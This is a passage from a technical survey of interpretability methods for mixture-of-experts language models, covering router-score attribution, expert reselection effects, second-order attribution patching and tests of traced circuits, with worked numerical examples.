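The normalization just before the router is the least troublesome of these. If the router has no biases, a different denominator multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. In the example, if removing the head's contribution shrinks the denominator by 20%, the margin becomes −0.31 instead of −0.25, and expert 3 scores higher either way. The gate weights do change, because a softmax depends on the gaps between scores.

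Biases break this rule because they don't scale with the rest of the score. Suppose the components give expert $i$ a disadvantage of 0.05 and the router biases give it an advantage of 0.10. Removing a contribution of +0.04 raises the disadvantage to 0.09, which should leave a margin of 0.01. But if the removal also shrinks the denominator by 20%, the disadvantage grows to 0.1125, which exceeds the advantage from the biases, and expert $i$ loses its place.

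Removing a head can also bring in an expert other than the two compared in the margin. Suppose the layer has a fourth expert with a score of −1.0, to which the head contributed −2.0. Without the head, expert 4 would score 1.0, ahead of expert 3 at 0.65 and expert 2 at 0.40. The margin between experts 2 and 3 correctly shows that expert 3 would outscore expert 2, but expert 4 would take expert 2's place. The researcher can avoid this mistake by subtracting the head's contribution from all the scores and ranking them again, which takes almost no computation.

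### What a correction bias adds

In a router that selects on the sigmoid $p_i$ of each score plus a correction bias $b_i$, the margin has a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not:

$$m = (p_i - p_j) + (b_i - b_j)$$

In the earlier example of such a router, the selected expert had a sigmoid value of 0.50 and a bias of +0.05, while its rival had 0.60 and −0.08. The selected expert's margin of 0.03 is the sum of a −0.10 difference in sigmoid values, which comes from the prompt, and a +0.13 difference in biases. The model's computation on this prompt favored the rival overall, so the biases decided the selection.

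The sigmoid also makes the prompt's part nonlinear. One way to split it is to freeze the ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{p_i - p_j}{s_i - s_j}$$

and multiply each component's contribution to the score difference by $\kappa$. Here the score difference is −0.405 and $\kappa$ is 0.247, so a head that adds 0.20 to the difference adds about 0.05 to the margin. The contributions again add up exactly, but only at the original scores. To predict the effect of a removal, the researcher should subtract the contribution from the scores and recompute the sigmoid.

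Adding the same amount to every score can change which experts these routers select, although it can't in a router that ranks the raw scores. Suppose the second expert's bias advantage were only 0.05. The router would then select the first expert, 0.60 to 0.55. Raising both scores by 2 moves the sigmoid values to 0.917 and 0.881, which are closer together because the sigmoid is flatter there. With its bias advantage, the second expert now has 0.931 and is selected instead.

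### Routing contributions in four models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, split router scores in OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. They did this recursively, first dividing each score among the token embedding and all earlier layers. They then divided each attention layer's share among its heads and the tokens they attended to, and each expert layer's share among the experts selected there. They used the same frozen denominator for every part and averaged the results over the first 32 tokens of thousands of web texts.

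They use the variance of a component's contributions across all the experts in a layer instead of a margin. Like a margin, the variance is unaffected by a constant shift, and it gives one number per component without the need to choose a rival. But it can rank components badly for a particular selection. Suppose a layer selects the top two of four experts, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. A component that adds 1 to the last expert's score has a variance of 0.19 but doesn't affect the selection. A component that adds 0.1 to the second score and subtracts 0.1 from the third has a variance of only 0.005, but without it the layer would select the third expert instead of the second.

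In all four models, the outputs of expert layers usually influenced later routing more than those of attention layers did, except in the early layers. The influence of the token embedding faded quickly with depth. Li and colleagues also found that a few experts influenced routing many layers later. In OLMoE, the influence of expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 peaked around layer 6. In Qwen3, expert 92 in layer 2 had the most influence on all the layers after it. Explaining one selection may therefore require explaining another much earlier in the model.

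Some of these experts have outputs of extreme magnitude, and variance grows with the square of that magnitude. If such an output hardly changes from token to token, it acts much like a fixed bias, so its high variance would not show that the router was responding to the prompt.

As a causal test, Li and colleagues removed each layer-1 expert's contribution from the router scores of layers 5, 10 and 15 in OLMoE and measured how far the originally selected experts moved in the ranking. Removing expert 9's contribution had by far the largest effect. The test recalculates finished scores without letting the change pass through the layers in between, so it mostly confirms that a high-variance term can reorder a list. A change in ranking also doesn't always change which experts are selected. If the top two of eight selected experts trade places, the average change in rank is 0.25, but the same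 eight experts run.

A separate, more informative ablation showed that expert 9 in layer 1 controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 becomes active, and that they strongly influence later routing only when both are active. A linear split lists their contributions separately, although removing expert 9 would also remove much of expert 14's contribution.

### Direct contributions and actual effects

The split counts only what a component wrote directly into the router's input. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, tested how well these direct contributions predict the effect of removing a component. They turned two small dense models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-3-270M, into mixture-of-experts models with 16 routed experts per layer and two selected per token. For 96 selections in each model family, they measured the margin between the second selected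 expert and the best unselected one. They then removed earlier contributions one at a time, let the rest of the model recompute, and recorded how much the margin changed.

Li and colleagues' method ranked the contributions moderately well. Its rank correlation with the measured effects averaged 0.57 in the SmolLM2-based models and 0.62 in the Gemma-based ones. Multiplying each contribution by the gradient of the margin raised these averages to 0.72 and 0.78, because the gradient includes paths through intermediate layers, which a direct contribution leaves out. However, the gradient scores don't add up to the margin, because an early component's score includes effects that also count toward later components.

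Javat and Kazakov propose changing the architecture so that part of the margin is easier to trace. Each token gets an additional vector of 128 numbers that only the routers read. Each expert layer adds an update to this vector, and the updates' contributions to a later margin add up exactly to the vector's total contribution. The routers depend heavily on this vector, since removing its contribution changed the selected pair of experts in 88% of decisions in the SmolLM2-based models and 70% in the Gemma-based ones.

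Even in this design, an update's exact contribution can poorly predict the effect of removing that update. In one training run per family, the exact contributions had rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.82 with the effects of removal, compared with 0.77 and 0.89 for the gradient method. The exact contributions also omit whatever reaches the router through the ordinary residual stream.

A researcher with an existing model can reasonably use the direct split to describe how a particular score arose and the gradient to choose which components to test. Both methods treat earlier selections as fixed, so neither is reliable when removing a component makes earlier layers switch experts.

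### Disabling a head and forcing an expert

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* reports interventions on the link between attention and routing in Qwen1.5-MoE. Disabling one attention head in layer 19 lowered the top four experts' average gating probability by 54% and the correct answer's mean reciprocal rank by 29%. (An answer's reciprocal rank is 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and so on.) Forcing expert 59 in layer 20 to run recovered 85% of the original mean reciprocal rank.

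The first intervention shows that the head matters for both the gating probabilities and the answer. It doesn't show that the change in routing made the answer worse, because the head's output also goes directly to experts and later attention layers. A fall in gating probability also doesn't prove that different experts ran, because the probabilities can become more even across all the experts while the same four remain the highest.

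Forcing the expert is better evidence that routing matters, because it changes the selection without restoring the head's output. The paper's description implies that the upstream signal was still impaired at the time. If so, forcing the expert raised performance from 71% of its original level to 85%, recovering about half of the loss. The other half could come from other experts, changed gate weights or the head's direct effects.

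Expert 59 might also improve answers whether or not the head is working. Forcing it with the head intact would test that, as would forcing a different expert with the head disabled. The description of the interventions includes neither control, and it gives no sample size or comparison with disabling another head. The results make a causal path from the head through expert 59 plausible, but they don't establish that the head selected that expert in particular. A margin split could show how much the head contributed to expert 59's lead over the best unselected expert.

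The paper also used integrated gradients to attribute expert activations to attention heads, and linked 28% of the attribution to specific heads. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper's example links a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, which is impossible in a single forward pass if the layer numbers are right.

### The parallel problem in attention

The frozen attention patterns in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues leave a similar gap. Explaining an attention score is harder in one respect, because it depends on the vectors at two tokens, the one attending and the one attended to:

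$$A' = x_d^{\top}\, \Omega\, x_s$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix of the head's weights. If 100 features are active at each token, the score splits into 10,000 pairs of features. A router score compares one token's vector with fixed weights, so the same 100 features give 100 terms.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace attention scores in dense models of up to about 2 billion parameters. They break $\Omega$ into directions and calculate how much each earlier component contributes along each one. They score these contributions with integrated gradients, then remove the highest-scoring ones until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They repeat the procedure on the components they find to build a graph. Franco and colleagues stress that a contribution matters only if it raises a token's score relative to those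 of competing tokens, which is also the reason for using a margin in a router.

Their removal procedure would suit routers because an expert loses its place as soon as its margin drops below zero, whereas an attention weight declines gradually and the researcher has to choose a threshold. If the denominator and the rival are held fixed, removing the largest positive contributions first gives the smallest set whose removal reverses the choice. In the example, that set contains only the attention head.

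The terms of an exact split can still be hard to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the contributions they found, then tested whether each description matched texts with a strong contribution more closely than it matched random texts. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the descriptions passed, but only 31% did in Gemma-2 2B.

Another approach replaces attention with more interpretable units. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes such graphs for the dense model Qwen3-1.7B, based on work by OpenMOSS. The graphs contain sparse attention units alongside transcoder features. For each attention unit, the interface lists the features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attending from one position to another. A linear router doesn't have to be replaced, because its scores already split into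 contributions from features.

### Adding router edges to an attribution graph

A margin can be a node in an attribution graph, labeled with its token, its layer and the two experts it compares. Its reading vector is the difference between their router weights, adjusted for normalization:

$$e_m = \frac{\gamma \odot (w_i - w_j)}{r}, \qquad A_{s \to m} = a_s\, d_s^{\top} J\, e_m$$

This is the usual edge formula with a new target, and the edge from a routed expert's neuron still includes that expert's gate weight as a factor. The edges, error terms and bias terms add up to the margin.

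A graph can't include every margin and stay readable. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, so a 20-token prompt has 960 margins even if the researcher computes only one per token and layer. It seems sensible to start with experts that have high attribution scores and then check the margins that are close to zero.

Margin nodes have incoming edges but no ordinary outgoing ones. The usual pruning rule assigns them no influence on the output, so it would delete them, along with any feature that acts only through the router. The researcher therefore needs a separate rule to keep them in the graph. Adding an edge from the scores to the gate weights would only partly solve this, because it would not capture the jump in output when the selection changes.

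The size of an edge into a margin is also a poor predictor of how a switch would change the output. In the example, the head's edge is 0.35 and the margin is 0.10. Removing a quarter of the head's contribution leaves the selection unchanged, while removing 30% makes expert 3 replace expert 2. Suppose the denominator is still frozen and the head affects neither expert 1's score nor what the experts would contribute to the logit. Removing the head's entire contribution then lowers the logit by 0.49, whereas a calculation that holds the original selection fixed would predict a rise of 0.20.

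If expert 3 contributed +1 to the logit instead of −2, the same switch would raise the logit by 0.13. The head's edge would still be 0.35, because it depends on the router's weights, not on what expert 3 computes.

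## Predicting interventions that make later layers switch experts

An edge into a selection margin can show that a change will make a later layer switch experts, but not how the switch will affect the output. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, by Xu and colleagues, tries to predict that effect. They first measure the error of gradient methods when later layers reselect experts, then use the outputs of experts that did not run to estimate the part of the effect that those methods miss.

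### The prediction task

The task is to predict how replacing one to three selected experts changes a model's preference between two answers. Xu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it, which select 8 of 256 and 8 of 128 experts per routed layer. Both models received the same 158 multiple-choice questions: 56 from MMLU-Pro, 52 from SuperGPQA and 50 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The quantity to predict is the change in the score gap

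$$F = \ell_a - \ell_b$$

where $\ell_a$ is the logit of the reference answer's token and $\ell_b$ that of its strongest competitor in the original run. Both tokens stay the same after the intervention. If the competitor could change, the gap would have another source of abrupt changes besides the router.

Every intervention acts at the last token of the prompt. It can edit any of three layers, numbered from zero: 27, 31 and 35 in Qwen, and 17, 21 and 25 in Gemma. In an edited layer, one of the 16 highest-scoring unselected experts replaces the selected expert ranked first, fourth or eighth, and the model recomputes the gate weights by its usual rule. If one of the three layers is unedited, it keeps its original experts, while all other layers can switch experts. Xu and colleagues ran each edited model to measure the true change in the gap, and they report the predictions' average absolute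 error in logits.

### Second-order attribution patching

An expert set is either replaced or not, so a gradient method needs a continuous path between the two cases. Xu and colleagues create one by having each edited layer write a weighted average of the original set's output and the edited set's output, with all the weight on the original at $t = 0$ and all of it on the edited set at $t = 1$. If $f(t)$ is the score gap along this path, attribution patching predicts that the replacement changes the gap by $f'(0)$, the slope at the start.

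Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for curvature:

$$\hat\Delta = f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)$$

The three-expert layer from the earlier sections has scores of 2, 1 and 0.9 and contributions of 3, 1 and −2. Raising the first score by 1 leaves the selection unchanged and increases the logit by 0.300. The slope alone predicts 0.393, which is too high because a softmax weight grows more slowly as it approaches one. Adding the curvature term, −0.091, brings the prediction to 0.302.

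Computing all the second derivatives of a large model is infeasible, but the formula needs only the curvature in one direction, which a Hessian-vector product gives with one additional backward pass. The pass has to go through the whole network because most of the relevant curvature arises in the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and that the two were almost uncorrelated.

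For larger changes, they divide the path into $K$ steps and apply the correction at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \left[\frac{f'(j/K)}{K} + \frac{f''(j/K)}{2K^2}\right]$$

If the third derivative never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the error with $K$ steps is at most $M/(6K^2)$, so going from one step to five makes the bound 25 times smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B, on a task where the model must predict which of two names comes next, the error for the five most important components was 19.8% with the slope alone, 8.4% with one second-order step and 3.5% with five. But one step can overshoot. On the same task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, and five steps brought it down to 18.0%.

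All of these models are dense. The error bound assumes a path without jumps, which a top-k router does not guarantee. Xu and colleagues used the slope, the one-step estimate and the five-step estimate as baselines. The five-step estimate recomputes the routing at each sample point.

### Fixing the later selections

To test whether reselection causes the errors, Xu and colleagues ran 32 joint interventions on each of 24 of the questions, 16 that edited two layers and 16 that edited three. They ran every intervention twice. In the first run, the later layers selected experts freely. In the second, the later layers outside the three designated ones reused their original sets of experts but recomputed everything else, including their gate weights.

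| | Qwen, free | Qwen, fixed | Gemma, free | Gemma, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step prediction error | 0.0553 | 0.00025 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Five largest effects identified | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

With the later layers' expert selections held fixed, the five-step method was almost exact. Its error fell on every question, by an overall factor of more than 200 on Qwen and nearly 90 on Gemma. Smaller effects can't explain this, because the mean effect of the interventions was still 91% of its original size on Qwen and 93% on Gemma.

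At least one later layer outside the three designated ones switched experts in 91.5% of the joint interventions on Qwen and 83.5% of those on Gemma. On average, 3.18 layers switched in Qwen and 2.27 in Gemma.

Using more steps barely reduced the error under free routing. On eight joint interventions per question, Qwen's error was 0.05692 with five steps and 0.05691 with twenty, while Gemma's was 0.11515 with five and 0.11344 with twenty. The jump decomposition predicts this, since finer steps approach only the smooth part of the change.

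This experiment can distinguish error caused by jumps from error caused by coarse sampling. Nguyen's could not, because its residual was still changing at 200 steps. Here the free-routing error stops changing as steps are added, and five steps are enough when the expert selection is fixed. Much of the difference probably comes from the integration paths. Nguyen integrated from an input of zero embeddings, whereas these interventions change a few expert outputs at one token.

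### Why the drop in error is not a share of the effect

The 99.5% drop in Qwen's error is the difference between the errors on two prediction problems, each with its own effect to predict, so it doesn't mean that reselection causes 99.5% of an intervention's effect.

The 91% figure compares average sizes and ignores signs, so it could instead make reselection seem to account for only the other 9%. If an intervention changed the gap by +0.10 under free routing and −0.10 with the later selections fixed, the size of the change would be fully retained even though reselection had reversed its direction.

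Comparing the same intervention under fixed selection and free routing measures the effect of reselection more directly. The absolute difference between the two runs averaged 0.0583 on Qwen and 0.1233 on Gemma, equal to 54% and 31% of the mean effect under free routing. Reselection can work against the rest of the effect, so even these percentages are not shares of the total. In the earlier feature example, the change was +0.152 under fixed selection and −0.636 under free routing, a difference 124% as large as the free-routing change.

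The five-step errors of 0.0553 and 0.1215 are very close to these average differences, so the gradient method's error is typically about as large as the change caused by reselection.

### Estimating the response to a switch

A gradient doesn't capture what the unselected experts would have written. Xu and colleagues therefore run the candidate experts in each layer on that layer's original input and record their outputs, along with all the router scores. They also compute two sets of derivatives, one for how a vector written in one layer would change the router scores in later layers and one for how it would change the final score gap.

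Let $g_s(z_s)$ be the list of gate weights in layer $s$, with zeros for the unselected experts, and suppose the router scores $z_s$ change by $d_s$. The gradient already accounts for a linear change in the weights, $L_s d_s$. The gate remainder is the rest:

$$r_s = g_s^{A}(z_s + d_s) - g_s(z_s) - L_s d_s$$

The superscript $A$ stands for the selection rule. An edited layer uses the expert set the intervention assigns it, and a later layer uses either its own top-k choice or its original set.

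In the three-expert layer, the original weights are 0.731, 0.269 and 0. If the third score rises by 0.2, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the weights become 0.711, 0 and 0.289. The linear term is zero, because expert 3 wasn't running, so the remainder is

$$r = (-0.020,\ -0.269,\ +0.289)$$

Multiplying these by the experts' contributions of 3, 1 and −2 and adding the results gives −0.907, which is the whole change in the logit. Subtracting the linear term matters when a selected expert's score changes. If the first score rose by 0.2 instead, the logit would increase by 0.075, with the gradient term contributing 0.079 and the remainder −0.004. Without the subtraction, nearly the whole change would be counted twice.

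A remainder also affects later routers, because the layer has written something that the gradient did not anticipate. Let $H_{ts}$ give the effect of the experts in layer $s$, per unit of gate weight, on the router scores in a later layer $t$, and let $R_s$ give their effect on the final score gap. Then

$$d_t = \sum_{s<t} H_{ts}\, r_s, \qquad S = \sum_s R_s\, r_s$$

The calculation passes through the layers once, in order, starting at the first edited layer. The scores there haven't changed, but the forced replacement makes the remainder nonzero. That remainder shifts the scores in later layers. If the shift changes which experts a later layer selects, that layer produces a large remainder of its own, which can cause further switches.

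Xu and colleagues carry out this calculation twice for each intervention. $S_{\text{free}}$ lets the later layers choose from their estimated scores, and $S_{\text{fixed}}$ keeps their original sets. The final prediction adds the difference to the one-step second-order estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0) + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

Suppose an edit in an earlier layer adds 0.30 to the logit directly and raises the third score by 0.2 in the three-expert layer. Suppose also that the experts' contributions stay the same and the direct effect has no curvature. The derivative then predicts +0.30. Five second-order steps predict about +0.22, because the last two sample points fall after the switch and pick up the slope there, but not the jump. The response with fixed selection is 0.30, and the response with free selection is 0.30 − 0.907 = −0.607. The corrected estimate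 is therefore

$$0.30 + (-0.607 - 0.30) = -0.607$$

which is the true effect in this example.

$S_{\text{free}}$ alone would give the same answer here, but in a real model it misses smooth curvature that the second-order estimate can capture, because it treats the computation between routers as linear and the experts' outputs as unchanged. Subtracting $S_{\text{fixed}}$ leaves mainly the effect of reselection and avoids counting the intervention's ordinary effect twice. Replacing the one-step estimate with the five-step estimate could count part of the switch twice, and in the example would give 0.22 − 0.907 = −0.687.

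The correction is exact only when the recorded quantities remain accurate after the edit. If expert 3's contribution rose from −2 to −1.5 because its input had changed, the true effect would be −0.463. The corrected estimate would be off by 0.14, still much less than the derivative's error of 0.76.

Errors in the estimated router scores can matter more. If the calculation predicted that the third score would rise by only 0.09, it would find no switch and return +0.30. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves that two sets of router scores select the same experts if each score differs between them by less than half the selection margin. After the edit in the example, the true margin is 0.1, so errors below 0.05 in the estimated scores can't change the predicted set. According to *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026),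 most of the space near a routing boundary lies near a tie between one selected and one unselected expert, so usually only two experts need to be compared. A large edit can still cross several such boundaries.

Gemma needs a correction because it normalizes the sum of its routed experts' outputs, as Kimi K3 does. Xu and colleagues compute the size of the new sum from the recorded outputs and divide the gate weights by it before applying the same formulas. They didn't fit any part of the correction to measured intervention effects, and they used it unchanged on all three datasets.

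### How well the correction works

The main comparison used 13 interventions on each of the 158 questions, nine with one replacement and four with two or three. The "no change" column gives the error from predicting that an intervention has no effect.

| Model and dataset | No change | Slope | One step | Five steps | Corrected | Reduction from five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0676 | 0.0629 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60.0% |
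| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0557 | 0.0521 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63.0% |
| Qwen, HLE | 0.0768 | 0.0357 | 0.0334 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 61.7% |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1478 | 0.1209 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47.4% |
| Gemma, SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0975 | 0.0790 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43.0% |
| Gemma, HLE | 0.2757 | 0.1031 | 0.0836 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22.4% |

Five of the six improvements are more than four times their standard errors. The exception is Gemma on HLE, where the improvement is 0.0146 with a standard error of 0.0094, and the corrected method did better on 36 of 50 questions.

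The response model is less reliable without the second-order estimate. Used alone, $S_{\text{free}}$ roughly halved the five-step error on Qwen, but on Gemma's HLE questions its error was 0.0750, higher than the five-step error of 0.0653. This fits the other Gemma results, in which curvature matters more. When expert selection was fixed inside the response model, errors were about the same as with the slope alone, so the gain comes from allowing the experts to switch.

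On the 32 joint interventions, the correction lowered the error from 0.0553 to 0.0304 on Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0717 on Gemma. The remaining errors are more than half the average difference between free and fixed routing, so much of reselection's effect seems to remain unpredicted. Some of the remaining error, though, could come from the one-step estimate of the smooth response.

A researcher might use such predictions to decide which interventions to examine more closely. Xu and colleagues used each method to pick the five of 32 joint interventions with the largest predicted effects. A random choice would find 15.6% of the true top five on average.

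| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| One second-order step | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| Five second-order steps | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Sum of measured single effects | 69.2% | 76.7% |
| Corrected | 79.2% | 83.3% |

Qwen's gain over five steps was 15.8 percentage points (standard error 6.5). Gemma's was 5.0 points (standard error 4.5), which could easily be noise. A later analysis of the 13 interventions on all 158 questions supports the improvement in ranking, although it mixes single and joint replacements. In that analysis, the gains were between 11.5 and 16.8 points in five of the six groups and 4.0 points for Gemma on HLE.

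The sum of measured single effects is an informative comparison because it uses results from the running model that the correction does not use. Each single effect includes any reselection that the replacement causes alone, but two replacements can together cause a switch that neither would cause separately. In the three-expert layer, two edits that each raise the third score by 0.06 have no effect individually. Together they raise it to 1.02, and the logit falls by 0.83.

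### Other estimators that account for reselection

Researchers who prune experts face a simpler version of the same problem, since deleting an expert makes the router choose another in its place. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, derive the exact change in a layer's output for a fixed input. For a logit, with $f$ the layer's total contribution, $c_i$ and $g_i$ the deleted expert's contribution and gate weight, and $c_r$ the replacement's contribution, it is

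$$\Delta = \frac{g_r\,(c_r - f) - g_i\,(c_i - f)}{1 - g_i + g_r}$$

Here $g_r$ is the replacement's exponentiated score divided by the sum of exponentiated scores for the original set. Deleting expert 2 from the three-expert layer gives $g_r = 0.243$ and a change of −0.711, the same result as rerunning the router. The formula requires one extra expert output per token, because the same next-best expert replaces any single deleted expert.

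In Song and Zheng's pruning tests on GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, models pruned using scores that included the replacement averaged 1.1 to 2.6 points higher over nine benchmarks than models pruned using scores that only rescaled the remaining experts. This held in all four comparisons. However, the formula covers only a single deletion in a single layer and does not follow the change into later routers, as the recurrence of Xu and colleagues does.

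*How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that seems at first to make reselection less important. It splits the effect of deleting an expert into the removed contribution and a residual from rerouting within the layer. Ignoring the residual hardly changed which experts would be pruned. In four models, the pruning lists made without it mostly overlapped by about 95% or more with lists based on the full effect, and the lowest overlap was about 85%.

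Those lists rank experts by the total size of their effects over about half a million tokens. A replacement can reverse an expert's effect on one answer without changing that expert's rank much, and the analysis doesn't include switches in later layers. The result is a good reason to ignore reselection when ranking experts for pruning, but it provides little evidence on whether one can ignore it when tracing a prompt.

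Another approach learns the errors of attribution patching from a small number of exact measurements. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a sample of components on a prompt, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the components they did not patch. They use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects. Compared with using all the measurements on those components, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B. For repeated prompts from one task, they also learned a separate correction for each component, which cut the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion.

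The method doesn't need to model expert reselection to correct for it, but the tests covered only dense models. It works when many errors share a sign or when a component's error recurs across prompts. The jumps caused by expert switches may not follow either pattern. Their sign depends on which experts are swapped, and a change that causes a switch on one prompt may be too small to cross the margin on another.

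Methods for training routers offer another way to give unselected experts a gradient. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) treats the selected set $I$ as a random draw from a distribution $\pi_\theta$ and differentiates the average loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathcal{L} - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(I \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\bigr]$$

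The first term raises the probability of expert sets that do better than a baseline $b$, so it includes the effect of choosing different experts. The second is the ordinary gradient for the drawn set. But this gradient describes an average over random choices, and an ordinary top-k router is deterministic. To apply the gradient to a particular prompt, a researcher would have to add randomness to the router, which changes the function under study.

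### Cost and untested uses

The correction is currently much slower than running the edited model. On one A100 GPU, preparing the response model for a Qwen question took 67 seconds, and computing the second-order estimates for 32 interventions took another 44. Running all 32 interventions took 2.3 seconds. For Gemma, the figures were 69, 11 and 2.1 seconds. More interventions would not make the full method worthwhile, because each second-order estimate takes longer than the edited run it would replace.

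The response model alone might save time in a very large search, since its coefficients can be reused for every intervention on a prompt. Preparing it on Qwen takes about as long as 920 edited runs, while 48 possible replacements in each of three layers give 117,648 possible interventions. Running all of them would take about 2.4 hours per question. Xu and colleagues don't report how long the response model takes to evaluate, and they don't test it in such a search. Its weaker results on Gemma are another reason for caution.

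The gains also depend on numerical precision. The main experiments used 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). Earlier measurements on the MMLU-Pro questions used 16-bit arithmetic (BF16), as Nguyen's experiment did. In these measurements, the corrected method's error on Qwen was only 6% lower than the error with five steps (0.1199 versus 0.1281). On Gemma it was 14% lower (0.1396 versus 0.1631). Xu and colleagues note that rounding of the scores needs separate treatment. The results in the table above may therefore not hold for a model running in BF16.

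The three edited layers are also fairly late in each network, which limits how many routers an edit can affect. An edit in an early layer would pass through more routers, and errors in the estimated scores could accumulate. Pruning results give some reason to expect this, since *TENP* (2026) found that removing experts from a DeepSeek model changed selection frequencies more in deeper layers. The experiments also don't cover changes at earlier tokens, which could reach the answer through attention, or effects beyond the next token.

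No one seems to have replicated the results or tested the correction on an attribution graph made of features or neurons. Extending the correction to these graphs looks straightforward, because the graph's edges already estimate how much an edit to a feature would shift each later router's scores. One could add this shift to $d_t$ before computing the remainders. However, the estimates may not be accurate enough, because a feature edit can be much larger or smaller than an expert replacement, and a transcoder's error terms may change when later layers switch experts.

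## Testing a traced circuit in the running model

An attribution graph predicts how later nodes and the output would respond if a researcher changed one of its nodes. In an expert model, the response depends on whether the routing can change, so a test has to cover free routing, fixed selection and fixed gate. No one appears to have published such a test for a graph of features or neurons, but researchers have tested graphs of dense models, forced tokens through particular experts, and steered expert models. A protocol can use methods from all three.

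### Replaying the original run

The researcher first records the routing, part of which serving software can supply. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, used an option in the SGLang inference engine that returns the indices of the selected experts for every token. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this gave eight indices per token in each of 40 layers. These indices are enough to replay a fixed selection. Researchers also need the gate weights to hold the gate fixed, and the scores of the unselected experts to explain a switch between experts, so most will have to add recording code to the model itself.

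The next step is to run the same prompt with the recorded routes and confirm that the original output returns, up to rounding. If the test covers several generated tokens, the researcher must feed in the original continuation, because the recorded routes don't fit different text. A mismatch usually means a coding error, such as pairing gate weights with the wrong experts or rescaling the weights in a model that doesn't rescale them. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) made a similar check in their patching experiments by replacing activations with their own recorded values and also rerunning the model without a patch.

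Replay code that does nothing would also return the original output, so replaying a deliberately wrong route is a useful check. In the three-expert layer from the earlier sections, forcing experts 1 and 3 to run while keeping the original scores should lower the logit by 0.711. If the logit stays at 2.462, the model isn't using the replayed indices.

Passing these checks shows only that the replay works. On the original prompt, all three treatments give the same output, so a wrong circuit would pass too.

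### Selections that change on their own

A selection can change without any intervention if two experts have nearly equal scores. In BF16, neighboring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so scores of 1.001 and 1.003 both round to 1, and the choice between the two experts depends on how the software breaks ties.

The order of additions can also change the result. In BF16, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it down, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Hardware usually keeps running sums in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Processing a text in a batch with others can change the order of additions, and therefore which experts the router selects for the same text.

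The researcher should run the unmodified prompt several times, both alone and in the experiment's batches, and log every expert selection that differs. If a layer's selection for a token varies across these runs, a change in that selection during the intervention is weak evidence that the intervention had an effect. Running one prompt at a time in 32-bit arithmetic reduces this variation, but the results may not carry over to a deployed model that runs in BF16.

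Small changes in context also alter many expert selections. Hayashi and colleagues compared generated programs that compiled to identical code and differed almost entirely in comments and blank lines. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of experts two sets share divided by the number of distinct experts across both. Where two programs had the same token, the index averaged 0.649, or about 6.3 of 8 experts shared. The experiment didn't repeat runs on identical text, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from numerical error.

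### Constrained patching in dense models

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs with what they call constrained patching. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its vector at each of them during a run would count part of its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 already alters what the model computes at layer 3. To avoid this, they choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what each feed-forward layer there would output if only the chosen feature changed. They hold the outputs at those values and let the model compute normally after the range, except that attention patterns keep their original values.

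This test can hardly contradict a direct edge because, with attention frozen, the changed feature affects its target through nearly the same linear map that defined the edge. If the range ends at the target's layer, the map is exactly the same. The test is more informative about effects further downstream. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, and B exciting C. Suppressing A lowers B almost by construction, but C will fall only if the model uses B in the way the graph describes.

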